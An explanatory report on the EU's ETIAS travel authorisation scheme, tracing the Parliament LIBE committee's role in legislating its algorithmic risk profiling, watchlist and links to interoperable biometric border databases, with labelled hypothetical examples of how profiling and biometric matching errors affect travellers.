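# The European Parliament's LIBE Committee and algorithmic risk profiling in ETIAS and the EU's interoperable border databases

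## ETIAS, the linked border databases and the committee that legislates for them

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is an advance travel permit that the European Union plans to require of foreign visitors who do not need a visa. Applicants will fill in an online form, and software will compare their answers with EU and international databases, with a watchlist of people whom authorities suspect of having committed, or think likely to commit, terrorism or other serious crime, and with a set of risk profiles. Each profile is a combination of traits, such as age range, nationality and occupation. If nothing matches, the applicant should receive the permit within minutes; otherwise, officials will examine the application by hand.

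The profiles are the contested part of ETIAS. A database match means that an authority has recorded something about a particular person or passport, whereas a profile match means only that the applicant resembles a group, such as one whose members often overstay. The European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) led Parliament's work on the 2018 law that permits this profiling and on the 2019 laws that link ETIAS to the EU's other border, migration and police databases. ETIAS was still not in operation in autumn 2026 and no authority had refused anyone a permit under it, so every claim about its effects rests on legal texts, preparatory documents and the experience of comparable systems.

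### Purpose, form and fee

The 2018 regulation requires authorities to judge before departure whether a visitor's presence would pose a security risk, a risk of illegal immigration or a high epidemic risk, according to the summary on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's procedure files. The permit covers stays of up to 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. It lasts three years, or until the passport expires. Border guards still decide whether to let the holder in. Airlines and shipping companies must check that passengers have a permit before they board.

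Citizens of 59 countries will need the permit to visit 30 European countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The Brussels Times' *EU wants to triple entry fee for visa-exempt travellers entering Europe* reports that 1.4 billion people are affected, a figure that includes everyone who might one day apply. Only about 30 million visa-free visitors come each year, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves ETIAS system for authorising visa-free third country travellers*. The scheme exempts refugees, ship and aircraft crews, and holders of long-stay visas, local border traffic permits or diplomatic passports, but it covers visa-exempt relatives of EU citizens.

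On the form, applicants give their identity, passport, address and contact details, their level of education and their job group. They also answer background questions, which in the 2018 text cover convictions for listed crimes in the previous ten years (twenty for terrorist offences), stays in a war or conflict zone in the previous ten years, and orders to leave a country.

The 2018 law set the ETIAS fee at €7. The Commission, the EU's executive, changed it before anyone had paid it, in a regulation of 16 July 2025 that the Council of the EU's *Note de transmission* (2025) passed on to national delegations. The fee is now €20, according to eu-LISA's *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, with exemptions for applicants under 18 or over 70 and for family members of EU citizens. Euronews (2025) reported that the increase should bring the EU budget another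 €300 million a year. At €13 more per applicant, that implies about 23 million people paying the fee each year.

### The surrounding databases

Five other large EU systems surround ETIAS:

- The Entry/Exit System (EES) records the border crossings of non-EU short-stay visitors, with face images and fingerprints.
- The Visa Information System (VIS) holds visa applications and the decisions on them, with applicants' fingerprints and photographs.
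- The Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts on wanted or missing people, on people whom border guards must turn away, and on stolen documents and other objects.
- Eurodac holds fingerprints and other data of asylum seekers and of people who crossed the border irregularly.
- ECRIS-TCN is an index of which member states hold criminal records on a given non-EU citizen.

ETIAS will also query data from the EU police agency Europol and from two Interpol databases, one of stolen and lost travel documents and one of documents linked to Interpol notices.

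### Who does what

The Commission proposes laws on the EU's border databases, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to them. In Parliament, the LIBE committee does the detailed work. One of its members, the rapporteur, drafts a position and negotiates it with the Council, while shadow rapporteurs follow the file for the other political groups. The full Parliament then votes. Once a law is in force, the Commission can fill in parts of it through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block by objecting.

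Two EU agencies and the participating states run ETIAS. eu-LISA, the agency for large-scale IT systems in borders, migration and justice, builds and maintains the software. Frontex, the border agency, hosts the ETIAS Central Unit, which writes, tests, revises and deletes the risk profiles, legally termed "specific risk indicators". The Central Unit also verifies each hit, meaning each match between an application and a database record, a watchlist entry or an indicator. If the hit is genuine or doubt remains, the application goes to the ETIAS National Unit of the responsible state, where officials decide on it.

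Officials have 96 hours to decide from the application, or from receiving any further information they asked for. The Commission warns that a decision can take up to 14 days if officials need more information and up to 30 if they want an interview, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. Applicants can appeal against a refusal in the state that issued it, under that state's law.

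The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU agencies handle personal data, and national data protection authorities oversee the National Units. This split affects anyone who contests a profile. If Portugal refused an application, the applicant would appeal there, but the indicator that led officials to look at it would have come from Frontex, in Warsaw.

### LIBE's record on ETIAS

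The Commission proposed ETIAS in November 2016. LIBE's rapporteur was Kinga Gál, a Hungarian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). On the day of the committee vote, she argued that border and police authorities had "almost no information" on dangerous visa-free travellers and that ETIAS would provide the missing information. The statement appears in EPP Group's *ETIAS* (2017) and at greater length in EU Reporter's *#ETIAS*.

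Gál's argument has some force, because visa applicants leave a file before they travel and visa-free travellers do not. But it supports some parts of ETIAS better than others. Gál spoke of learning more about people connected to terrorist networks before they arrive. EU Reporter's text around her remarks describes checks against security databases and a watchlist, which find people already known to an authority. Her quoted remarks do not mention the risk indicators, which are meant to pick out people about whom no authority has recorded anything.

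In its opinion on the ETIAS proposal, which Parltrack summarises, the EDPS called for convincing evidence that the system needed profiling. It wanted the law to define irregular migration and security risks, and it wanted a full assessment of the screening rules' effect on fundamental rights before anyone used them. It also questioned the collection of health data and warned that information gathered for very different purposes would become available to a wider range of authorities. Parltrack's *Activities of Jan Philipp ALBRECHT related to 2016/0357A(COD)* lists 174 amendments by Albrecht, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, including one to reject the proposal outright.

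LIBE adopted Gál's report on 19 October 2017, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate with Council on travel authorisation system*. The committee kept the profiling but added safeguards, which the European Parliament's *European travel information and authorisation system (ETIAS)* (2017) sets out. No National Unit could make a decision based solely on a hit against a risk indicator. An independent ethics board would regularly audit the processing of applications. Europol would have to assess whether each watchlist entry was necessary and proportionate, and the EDPS would audit the list. LIBE also wanted a €10 fee, waived for students, researchers and everyone over 60, and wanted to exempt coach companies from the duty to check permits.

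Negotiations with the Council took four political and 26 technical meetings over a year and a half, Gál told the plenary on 4 July 2018 (European Parliament, 2018). She called the result a textbook case of good joint lawmaking. The next day Parliament approved the ETIAS regulation by 494 votes to 115, with 30 abstentions. A companion law on Europol's ETIAS tasks passed by 489 to 117, with 28 abstentions, according to Parltrack.

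Some of LIBE's safeguards were weakened in the final law. The ethics board became a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which advises and appraises but does not carry out the regular audits the committee wanted. The €10 fee became €7, and coach operators now have seats in eu-LISA's working group for carriers. The law forbids discrimination on a long list of grounds and keeps a version of the rule against basing a decision on an indicator alone. It meets the EDPS's request for evidence less directly, by requiring the Central Unit to assess its indicators before use and evaluate them afterwards, so the office that writes the profiles is also the first to assess them.

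### Interoperability and the 2021 amendments

While LIBE was finishing ETIAS, the Commission proposed making the databases searchable together, which it called interoperability. The plan needed two parallel regulations because not every country takes part in every area of EU border and police cooperation. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, was rapporteur for the regulation on borders and visas, and Nuno Melo, a Portuguese EPP member, was rapporteur for the one on police and judicial cooperation, asylum and migration. Agence Europe reported that LIBE reached its position on 15 October 2018. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in February 2019, and the plenary debated both files on 27 March, as the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2019) records.

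On 16 April 2019 Parliament approved the borders and visa regulation by 511 votes to 123 and its companion regulation by 510 to 130, with 9 abstentions each, according to eu-LISA. The share of those voting who were opposed had barely changed since the ETIAS vote, at between a sixth and a fifth each time.

Lenaers spoke of "closing blind spots" in EU security. His group's statement, *Making the best of connected information on migration and crime* (EPP Group, 2019), added that connecting scattered records would make it harder for criminals and people staying illegally to hide. The EDPS's opinion on ETIAS had already raised the main objection. A person gives fingerprints to an asylum office, or a job title to a travel portal, for one purpose, and linking the databases opens that information to officials with another. Supporters can reply that the new laws restrict who may search and for what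 purpose. How well those limits work depends on how the shared components are designed and who checks the searches.

The 2018 regulation named the databases that ETIAS would consult, but each database's own founding law also had to permit the queries. Parliament and the Council dealt with this in July 2021 through three amending regulations (2021/1150, 2021/1151 and 2021/1152), which set the conditions under which ETIAS may search the other systems, including ECRIS-TCN.

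### What LIBE can do once a law is in force

Once a law is adopted, LIBE can no longer rewrite it, but it can invite the heads of eu-LISA and Frontex to answer questions, and its members can put written questions to the Commission. In 2021 it set up a working group to examine Frontex's conduct regarding alleged violations of fundamental rights at the external borders. It can also ask Parliament's research services for studies. Susie Alegre, Julien Jeandesboz and Niovi Vavoula wrote one on ETIAS for the committee in 2017, while the proposal was still under discussion.

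Its one binding power concerns delegated acts. Parliament has two months to object to one under the ETIAS regulation, extendable by another two. LIBE can propose an objection, but the plenary has to pass it with a majority of all members, including those absent. In the 705-seat Parliament of 2021, that meant 353 votes. Members cannot amend the act, so an objection stops all of it. If neither Parliament nor the Council objects, the act enters into force, even if no vote has taken place.

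The most important test so far was the Commission's 2021 delegated decision on the ETIAS risks, file 2021/2994(DEA). The 2018 law left the Commission to specify what counts as a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk. According to Parltrack's summary, the decision does this mainly by laying down a method. The Central Unit takes statistics on overstays, refusals of entry and refusals of travel authorisation, and looks for groups of travellers with abnormal rates. It then works out which characteristics those groups share, and whether they correlate with answers on the application form. Member states add their own analyses of security threats and of abnormal overstay and refusal rates, and review them every six months. Epidemic risks come from health assessments. The indicators are based on the resulting sets of characteristics.

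LIBE did not object. Parltrack's record lists it as lead committee with no rapporteur, and goes from "awaiting committee decision" to the act's entry into force. It is unclear why LIBE did not object. Members may have studied the method and accepted it, or the deadline may simply have passed. The Commission had consulted the EDPS, Frontex, Europol and eu-LISA, which may have reassured them. Either way, the method for building the profiles became law without a recorded vote in Parliament, at the last stage where Parliament had a veto. The Central Unit writes the actual indicators, and Parliament cannot block those.

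The Commission set the €20 fee by delegated act as well. The procedure requires only that neither Parliament nor the Council object, as the Commission explained in a statement in The Brussels Times, although Euronews wrote that both would "have to endorse" the fee. Delegated acts also govern how ETIAS money reaches the states. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets out financial arrangements for launch of ETIAS system* describes one that the Commission adopted on 16 February 2026.

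### Where the rollout stands

In 2018 officials expected ETIAS to start in 2021. The start has been postponed repeatedly, most recently to the last quarter of 2026, and the EES is the main cause of the latest delay. The EES has been in full operation since 10 April 2026, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, but border posts could temporarily stop taking and checking biometric data when queues grew too long.

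That flexibility formally ended on 6 September. Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that nine countries then received more time. Liang (2026) wrote in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that the arrangement is informal and has no end date.

Over the summer, the official ETIAS website removed its reference to a late 2026 launch, and in July the Commission told Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place". Traveltalk relayed a Financial Times report that eu-LISA no longer considered a 2026 start feasible. The agency's management board was due to discuss a revised plan in September, according to Corry (2026) in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*. By mid-October there was still no public date, and a start before 2027 looked unlikely, according to Corry (2026) in *ETIAS launch delayed again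 as border control warns of scam sites*.

ETIAS depends on the EES for data as well as for the timing of its launch. The Central Unit will derive its indicators from overstay and refusal statistics, which come largely from EES records. If the nine countries register travellers incompletely, those statistics may be skewed before the first profile exists, and how much will depend on what they leave out.

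ETIAS will also not be fully enforced as soon as it launches. The Connexion describes a six-month transition in which travellers without a permit can still enter, followed by six months of leniency for people making their first trip since the launch. Even if ETIAS started in January 2027, full enforcement would not begin until early 2028.

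## How the screening rules and the watchlist sort travellers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240*, which created ETIAS, sets out the steps between an application and a decision. The 2021 amendments changed several of these steps.

### From the form to the decision

After the applicant completes the form and pays the fee, the ETIAS central system opens a file and runs four checks. It compares the applicant's data with the EU, Europol and Interpol databases, checks for a "yes" to any background question, searches the watchlist, and compares some of the answers with the specific risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system issues the permit without an official looking at the file.

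The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021) extended the period covered by the questions about crime beyond that set in 2018, to 15 years, or 25 for terrorist offences.

After a hit on a database or an indicator, the Central Unit has 12 hours to check whether the applicant's data match the record or indicator. If they do not, and there is no other hit, staff delete the false hit and the system issues the permit. If they do match, or if doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the file goes to a National Unit. An application whose only problem is a "yes" to a background question goes there directly. Since 2021 watchlist hits have also bypassed the Central Unit's check.

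The National Unit of the state whose data produced the hit normally handles the file. An indicator hit does not come from any state's data, so if there is no other hit, the file goes to the country where the applicant intends to stay first.

Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* requires officials to refuse an application if the Schengen Information System (SIS) lists the passport as lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated, or if it contains an alert ordering border guards to turn the applicant away. Otherwise, officials assess the risk and decide. They can ask for documents, which the applicant must send within ten days. As a last resort, they can interview the applicant, by video link if the nearest consulate is more than 500 km away.

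If another state supplied the data behind the hit, that state has 60 hours to give an opinion. Silence counts as approval, but if the opinion is negative, the responsible state must refuse the travel authorisation. Europol also has 60 hours to give an opinion when it supplied the data. The National Unit does not have to follow a negative opinion from Europol, but it must record its reasons if it disagrees.

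### Database records and watchlist entries

Under the 2021 amendment, a partial match is enough for a database hit, and the Commission sets the conditions by delegated act.

Some records are doubtful. The legal scholars Karaiskou and Vavoula point out in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that governments have used Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad. Sylvie Guillaume, the Socialist shadow rapporteur, wanted the Central Unit to verify whether such alerts were justified, according to Parltrack's *115 Amendments of Sylvie GUILLAUME related to 2016/0357A(COD)*. The amended law instead bars ETIAS from querying Interpol's databases if the query would reveal anything to the alert's owner. This narrower safeguard keeps a hostile government from learning of the trip, but the alert still counts against the traveller.

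The watchlist, governed by Articles 34 and 35 of the ETIAS Regulation, is for people whom authorities suspect but who have no SIS alert. Europol or a member state may enter data on someone it suspects of a terrorist or other serious offence. It may also enter someone who has committed no offence if it has "factual indications or reasonable grounds" to believe that the person will commit one.

A watchlist entry needs only one item from a list that includes surname, date of birth, passport, home address, email address, phone number and IP address. First names are optional. An entry could therefore contain only a phone number, and anyone who now uses that number could match it.

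Before adding an entry to the watchlist, the authority must judge whether the information is adequate, accurate and important enough. It must use an eu-LISA tool to estimate how the entry would affect the share of applications that officials process by hand. It must also search SIS, because data already in an SIS alert may not go on the watchlist. Information that meets the conditions for an SIS alert should go into SIS instead. Authorities must review their entries at least once a year.

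Under Articles 34 and 35, an authority can add an entry to the watchlist without outside approval. LIBE had wanted Europol to assess whether each entry was necessary and proportionate. The Central Unit's check has also been removed, so a National Unit officer is the first person to compare the applicant with the entry.

### How officials build an indicator

Setting the indicators takes three stages. The Commission first defines the risks in general terms by delegated act, which LIBE let pass in 2021. It then specifies the actual risks in an implementing act, which it must review at least every six months. Finally, the Central Unit turns those risks into combinations of traits.

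The 2021 decision relies on evidence from overstay and refusal statistics, member states' reports and health assessments. Article 33 also requires states to support their reports with facts. ETIAS will have no refusal statistics of its own when it starts, so the first indicators must be based on the other sources.

The Central Unit may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group in an indicator. It may not base an indicator on sex or age alone. It also may not use information that reveals an applicant's race, colour, ethnic or social origin, birth, genetic features, disability, sexual orientation, language, property, beliefs or opinions of any kind, or membership of a trade union or national minority. The rules do not expressly ban using nationality alone, but the requirement of a "combination of data" probably excludes it.

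The unit must consult the ETIAS Screening Board, made up of representatives of the National Units, Frontex and Europol, whenever it writes, assesses or revises an indicator. The board's role is advisory, as Riehle (2024) explains in *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*.

### What changed after the 2016 proposal

The Commission's 2016 text described the screening rules as an algorithm for comparing applications with risk indicators, but did not call this profiling. The final Article 33 describes them as "an algorithm enabling profiling". It uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Guillaume's amendment to the paragraph did not contain the phrase, but Parliament and the Council agreed on it in the final law. This wording makes it hard for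 an authority to argue that the comparison is only data matching.

LIBE most clearly influenced the rules on refusals. The 2016 text only required National Units to assess the risk after an indicator hit and decide. LIBE wanted to forbid decisions based solely on such a hit. The final Article 26 forbids National Units from deciding "automatically" on the basis of a hit and requires an individual assessment in every case. The ban on automatic decisions is weaker than LIBE's wording because it does not cover an official who opens a file, sees the hit and refuses solely because of it. Only the duty to assess each person individually prevents such a refusal.

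Guillaume also got most of her longer list of forbidden grounds adopted, including colour, language, social origin, property and disability. She wanted to exclude sex and age altogether, and seems to have wanted education and occupation left out of the comparison, but the screening rules can still use all four. According to Parltrack, Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, sought to delete the recitals on the screening rules and the watchlist and to drop irregular migration from the system's purposes, but none of these changes made it into the final text.

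Under the 2016 text, the Commission would have specified the risks by delegated act, which Parliament can block. The final law reduced Parliament's influence by moving the specific risks into an implementing act, which a committee of national representatives votes on and Parliament cannot veto.

### One applicant, one indicator

Marta, an invented applicant, wants to spend three weeks in Portugal. She is 26, works in a restaurant kitchen and lives in the second-largest city of a visa-exempt country. In this example, travellers from her country overstay unusually often, and the Central Unit traces most of the excess to catering workers in their twenties from her city. It creates an indicator from nationality, city, age range (20 to 29) and job group.

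Marta has never overstayed, and no database or watchlist holds a record against her, but she has all four traits. The Central Unit easily confirms the match because she entered the data herself. Portugal's National Unit receives the file and asks for more documents. She has ten days to send them, and officials then have 96 hours to decide unless they want an interview. A 30-year-old colleague from the same kitchen, with the same travel plans, gets the permit within minutes.

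Legally, a false hit is a mismatch of data, as when the software confuses two people with similar names. Marta really has the listed traits, so her hit is not false, and the Central Unit's check cannot clear her, however harmless she is. The Unit must report regularly to the Commission and eu-LISA on false hits, but only those from the database checks. Evidence on how often indicators flag people like Marta will have to come from National Units' decisions and the Central Unit's evaluations.

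The number of travellers like Marta depends heavily on how common the risk is. Let *p* be the share of applicants who pose the risk, *s* the share of those applicants the indicator flags, and *f* the share of all other applicants it flags. The share of flagged applicants who pose the risk is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The figures below are made up and use the same *s* and *f* in both columns.

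| Per million applicants (invented figures) | Rare risk | Common risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who pose the risk | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 600 | 30,000 |
| Harmless people flagged (2%) | 19,980 | 19,000 |
| Share of hits that point to a real risk | 2.9% | 61% |

For the rare risk, officials examine about 34 people for each one who poses it, while 400 others who pose it get their permits automatically unless another check identifies them. Terrorism is far rarer than the risk in either column, but overstaying may be fairly common in some groups. Indicators are therefore more likely to be useful against overstaying than for the security purpose that Kinga Gál, LIBE's rapporteur, stressed in 2017.

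The Commission's 2016 proposal defended keeping applicants' data for five years partly because broader statistics would reduce "false positives". Guillaume wanted to keep refused applicants' data for two years, and Albrecht for one. Shorter storage protects those applicants but leaves less data for testing the indicators.

Airline passenger data offer a comparison. In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 21 June 2022), the EU's Court of Justice examined a law under which police units check passengers' booking data against databases and pre-determined criteria. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected the automated match for at least five out of six people identified. That figure covers both types of check, so it is only a rough guide to how profiles alone perform.

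### Nationality, residence and ethnic origin

Article 33 permits nationality and city of residence but forbids information "revealing" ethnic or social origin. These provisions can conflict when a minority lives mainly in one city or works mainly in one trade, because an indicator can then single out the minority without naming it. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that nationality, age, sex, city and occupation can together serve as a proxy for social origin. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022), in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, call the ETIAS process an instrument of "differential exclusion" that could harm certain groups of travellers.

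The British government scrapped a similar tool, which sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, after campaigners challenged it in court as discriminatory. New Zealand halted another, which ranked deportation cases, after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students.

Defenders of ETIAS can reply that visa policy already sorts people by nationality, and much more bluntly. Checking a small group of applicants more closely is milder than requiring visas from a whole country, and if the group's overstay rate really is high, officials have a reason to check. This argument is fairly strong for nationality but weaker for city and occupation, the traits most likely to narrow a national group to an ethnic or social one.

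Under the passenger-data ruling, criteria that look neutral must not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage, and authorities must consider facts in a person's favour as well as those against. The ruling interprets a different law, aimed at terrorism and serious crime, but it rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. It will be difficult to establish whether an indicator meets the ruling's requirements. ETIAS does not collect applicants' ethnicity, so the Central Unit cannot simply count how many members of a minority it has flagged. It would need outside data, such as a census showing who lives and works where.

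### Old refusals in new rules

Refusal statistics partly reflect whom officials chose to examine. This effect is especially strong in ETIAS because the system approves everyone without a hit. Suppose two groups pose the same risk and an indicator covers only one of them. Officials will refuse some members of that group, but no one in the other group unless another check flags them. The difference in refusal rates can then serve as evidence for keeping the indicator. Karaiskou and Vavoula warn of such self-fulfilling prophecies.

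Overstay records are a better source because they show whether a person left on time, regardless of what officials expected. The Central Unit could compare people whom it flagged but a National Unit approved with similar people who had no hit. If both groups overstay equally often, the indicator is probably worthless. The six-monthly review of the risks would be a good time for this test. But Article 33 lists both refusals and overstays without giving either more weight, so the protection depends on how the Central Unit uses them.

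A self-learning system could make the loop faster and harder to see. In the passenger-data case, the Court ruled out systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. ETIAS seems to comply at the matching stage, because staff have to establish the indicators. Machine learning could still be used earlier. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite an unpublished 2022 eu-LISA report on using AI to find risk patterns in the databases' shared statistics. Software that updated the indicators by itself would not meet the Court's condition, but software that only proposed patterns probably would if staff examined each one and could explain it.

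### Whether officials will overrule a hit

Article 26 makes a person responsible for every refusal, but that person sees the hit before deciding. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite experiments in which people gave automated advice more weight when it agreed with what they already believed. An officer who already distrusts young workers from a particular country may take an indicator hit as confirmation. Karaiskou and Vavoula add that the ETIAS regulation does not require officials to base their assessment on facts about the individual.

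The law requires the file to show which staff member assessed the risk, what data lay behind the hit and why the officer issued or refused the permit. An auditor could use these records to count how often each National Unit refuses after an indicator hit and to read the reasons. The auditor could then easily spot a unit that refused nearly everyone in identical words.

Such a pattern would also raise a problem under the SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. ETIAS divides the work in a similar way, since Frontex produces the hit and a National Unit decides.

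The comparison is limited because a poor score in the German case almost always led to refusal, whereas an ETIAS hit by itself leads only to an examination. The SCHUFA reasoning would apply most strongly if National Units in practice refused most people with indicator hits and added little judgement of their own, but nobody can know whether they will before ETIAS starts.

### What refused applicants can find out

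A person who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what caused it. Derave and colleagues read the regulation as requiring officials to name a ground for refusal but not to explain it. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that the standard refusal form requires more, because officials must fill in a free-text box with the relevant facts and reasoning. They still fear that an applicant may learn only that he or she poses an "illegal immigration risk", for example, and never that a profile was involved.

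The 2021 amendment eases this fear somewhat. During an appeal, the applicant now gets access to the information in the file, subject to data protection rules, and the file contains a reference to every hit. But this access comes only after the applicant has appealed, and in the passenger-data case the Court required that people be able to understand how the criteria and software work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. Authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves at the administrative stage. Under that standard, officials would have to tell Marta in the refusal letter that software had matched her with a risk profile, and why, after reading her documents, they still thought she would overstay.

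The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board produced a note on judicial remedies in November 2025. According to *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025), the note covers clear reasons for refusals, access to files, and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. National authorities and EU agencies were examining the note at the time.

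*ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that in June 2025 the board also discussed the methodology for the screening rules and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. In April 2026 it discussed evaluation before and after use, according to FRA. ETIAS was not yet running, so there were no results to evaluate.

The five members of the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board are Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer and representatives of Frontex's Consultative Forum on Fundamental Rights, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and FRA. The board is only advisory. It makes recommendations to the Screening Board, which may ask for its opinion on indicators but, according to Frontex, does not have to. The Central Unit must consult the Screening Board on indicators, but it can adopt one against the Screening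 Board's advice.

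## How interoperability and shared biometric matching connect the databases

The ETIAS form doesn't ask for fingerprints or a facial photograph, so the screening rules use only what applicants type. But most of the databases around ETIAS hold biometric data, and the EU connects them to ETIAS through names, birth dates and passport numbers. The European Union's two interoperability laws, *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019) and its companion, Regulation 2019/818 (EUR-Lex, 2023), create the same four components.

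### The four components

| Component | What it does | What it holds | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European search portal | Sends one query to several databases at once | Search logs, but no traveller records | 12 June 2026 |
| Shared biometric matching service | Compares fingerprints and faces across databases | Templates, which are mathematical descriptions of fingerprints and faces | 19 May 2025 |
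| Common identity repository | Gathers each person's identity records in one file | Names, birth details, passport data, fingerprints and face images | 12 June 2026 |
| Multiple-identity detector | Flags people who may appear under several identities | Links between records in different databases | No public date |

An officer at Lisbon airport who searches for a passport number uses the European search portal. If the officer takes fingerprints, the shared biometric matching service looks for similar ones, and the common identity repository supplies the name recorded with them. The multiple-identity detector will matter when that name differs from the one in the passport.

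The repository takes only identity and passport data from ETIAS. It would hold the name and passport number of Marta, the invented kitchen worker, but her job and education would stay in ETIAS. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) points out that ETIAS is the only one of the six systems without biometric data, so the matching service takes nothing from it. Marta's facial image and fingerprints would enter the linked databases when border guards registered her in the EES.

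The matching service opened with 400 million templates, according to Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control*. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, dates the start to 19 May 2025. According to eu-LISA, it first served the visa database and the EES. The Commission set the start dates of the portal and the repository in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026) and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026). Both systems went live with the new Eurodac, eu-LISA confirmed.

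SIS is further behind. According to eu-LISA's *Outlook 2026*, the agency plans to finish designing SIS's connection to the components and start developing it in 2026. Biometric Update's *eu-LISA positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026) reports that the detector was still under development in March. In June, eu-LISA was still working on the detector's connection to Eurodac, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics interoperability* (2026). The detector was due by the last quarter of 2026 under a 2023 timetable, according to Biometric Update's *EU target for interoperable police border biometrics databases delayed until 2027*, but ministers then also expected ETIAS in May 2025.

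eu-LISA's management board adopted a new roadmap for 2027 and 2028 in November 2025 and discussed indicative plans up to 2030 two months later. The agency has budgeted about €169 million for the interoperability components from 2026 to 2028, according to eu-LISA's programme for those years.

### How a biometric match works

To make a fingerprint template, software measures features such as the points where ridges end or split. The regulation requires that nobody be able to rebuild the original print or face from a template. To compare two templates, the software calculates a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. Two scans of the same finger are never quite identical, because skin dries out and pressure varies, so the threshold has to allow for some difference.

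Biometric matching can produce two kinds of error. A false match occurs when two people's templates are similar enough to pass the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the software fails to recognise someone whose template it already has. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. Fingerprint systems can also work badly for children and people with worn fingertips, such as some guitarists, as Yang and colleagues note.

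The number of false matches depends as much on the number of comparisons as on the error rate. At an automatic gate, software may compare a traveller's face only with the photograph in the passport. To find out whether the same person has a record under another name, it has to search the whole database. If the database holds *N* people and each comparison has a false match rate *f*, one search produces *Nf* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the errors are independent.

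In a hypothetical database of 100 million people, a search with a false match rate of one in a billion has about a 9.5% chance of matching a stranger. If border posts searched for 10,000 new travellers in a day, roughly 950 of them would match somebody else. A rate of one in a million would be harmless at a passport gate, but here it would return about 100 strangers per search. If 200 of the day's travellers already had a record and the false non-match rate were 1%, the software would miss two of them.

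The real service may do much better, because combining several fingerprints with a facial image can sharply reduce false matches. It may also do worse for some groups, because errors are not independent (relatives, for example, tend to look alike).

eu-LISA does not appear to have published an error rate that would settle the matter. The regulation leaves performance requirements to a Commission implementing act and tells eu-LISA to set up ways of evaluating accuracy. The agency's 2026–2028 programme aims for 99.9% availability for most of the central databases and sets targets for response times, but its operating targets for the databases include none for wrong matches. According to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), a journalist's account of the project, eu-LISA reports that the matching service uses artificial intelligence to improve speed and accuracy. Without published error rates,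 outsiders cannot check how much it helps.

### From a match to a coloured link

Once the detector is running, it will look for matches in other databases whenever an authority creates or updates a relevant record, including an ETIAS application. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* gives the resulting links four colours:

- White: the records belong to one person, who has a lawful reason for any differences, such as a new surname after marriage.
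- Yellow: the records may conflict, and no official has checked them yet.
- Green: an official has concluded that the records belong to two different people.
- Red: an official has concluded that someone is using several identities, or another person's identity or passport, without justification.

Suppose Marta lands in Lisbon and her fingerprints falsely match those of a woman who once applied for a visa under another name. The detector creates a yellow link. The border officer must start checking it in Marta's presence, listen to her explanation and, where possible, finish within 12 hours. The officer must not refuse her entry because of the link alone, but Marta may have to wait at the border during the check.

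The officer then has to choose a colour for the link, but none of the options in the 2019 text fits. Article 31 allows green, the natural choice, only if the records have different biometric data, or if they share a passport and one database has no biometrics. When the biometric data match and the names differ, the only listed outcomes are white and red, and both treat the records as one person's. The drafters seem to have assumed that a biometric match is always right. A careful officer would compare the two sets of fingerprints, see that they differ and try to have the link deleted. The regulation expressly provides for deleting wrong green, white and red links, but its rules on yellow ones are less clear.

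If the officer instead decides that Marta has used a false identity, the link turns red. The repository then stores both women's data in one file. Any authority with access to at least one of the connected databases can see the link and which databases hold the records. No authority may penalise Marta solely because the link exists, but border guards should take the linked identity data into account on her next trip.

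The officer must normally give her a form with a reference number, the name of the responsible authority and the address of a web portal where she can ask for corrections. Authorities can withhold this information to protect security or an investigation. Any authority with evidence that a red link is wrong must check it and correct or delete it immediately. The exception is links to certain SIS alerts, which go to the national office responsible for the alert.

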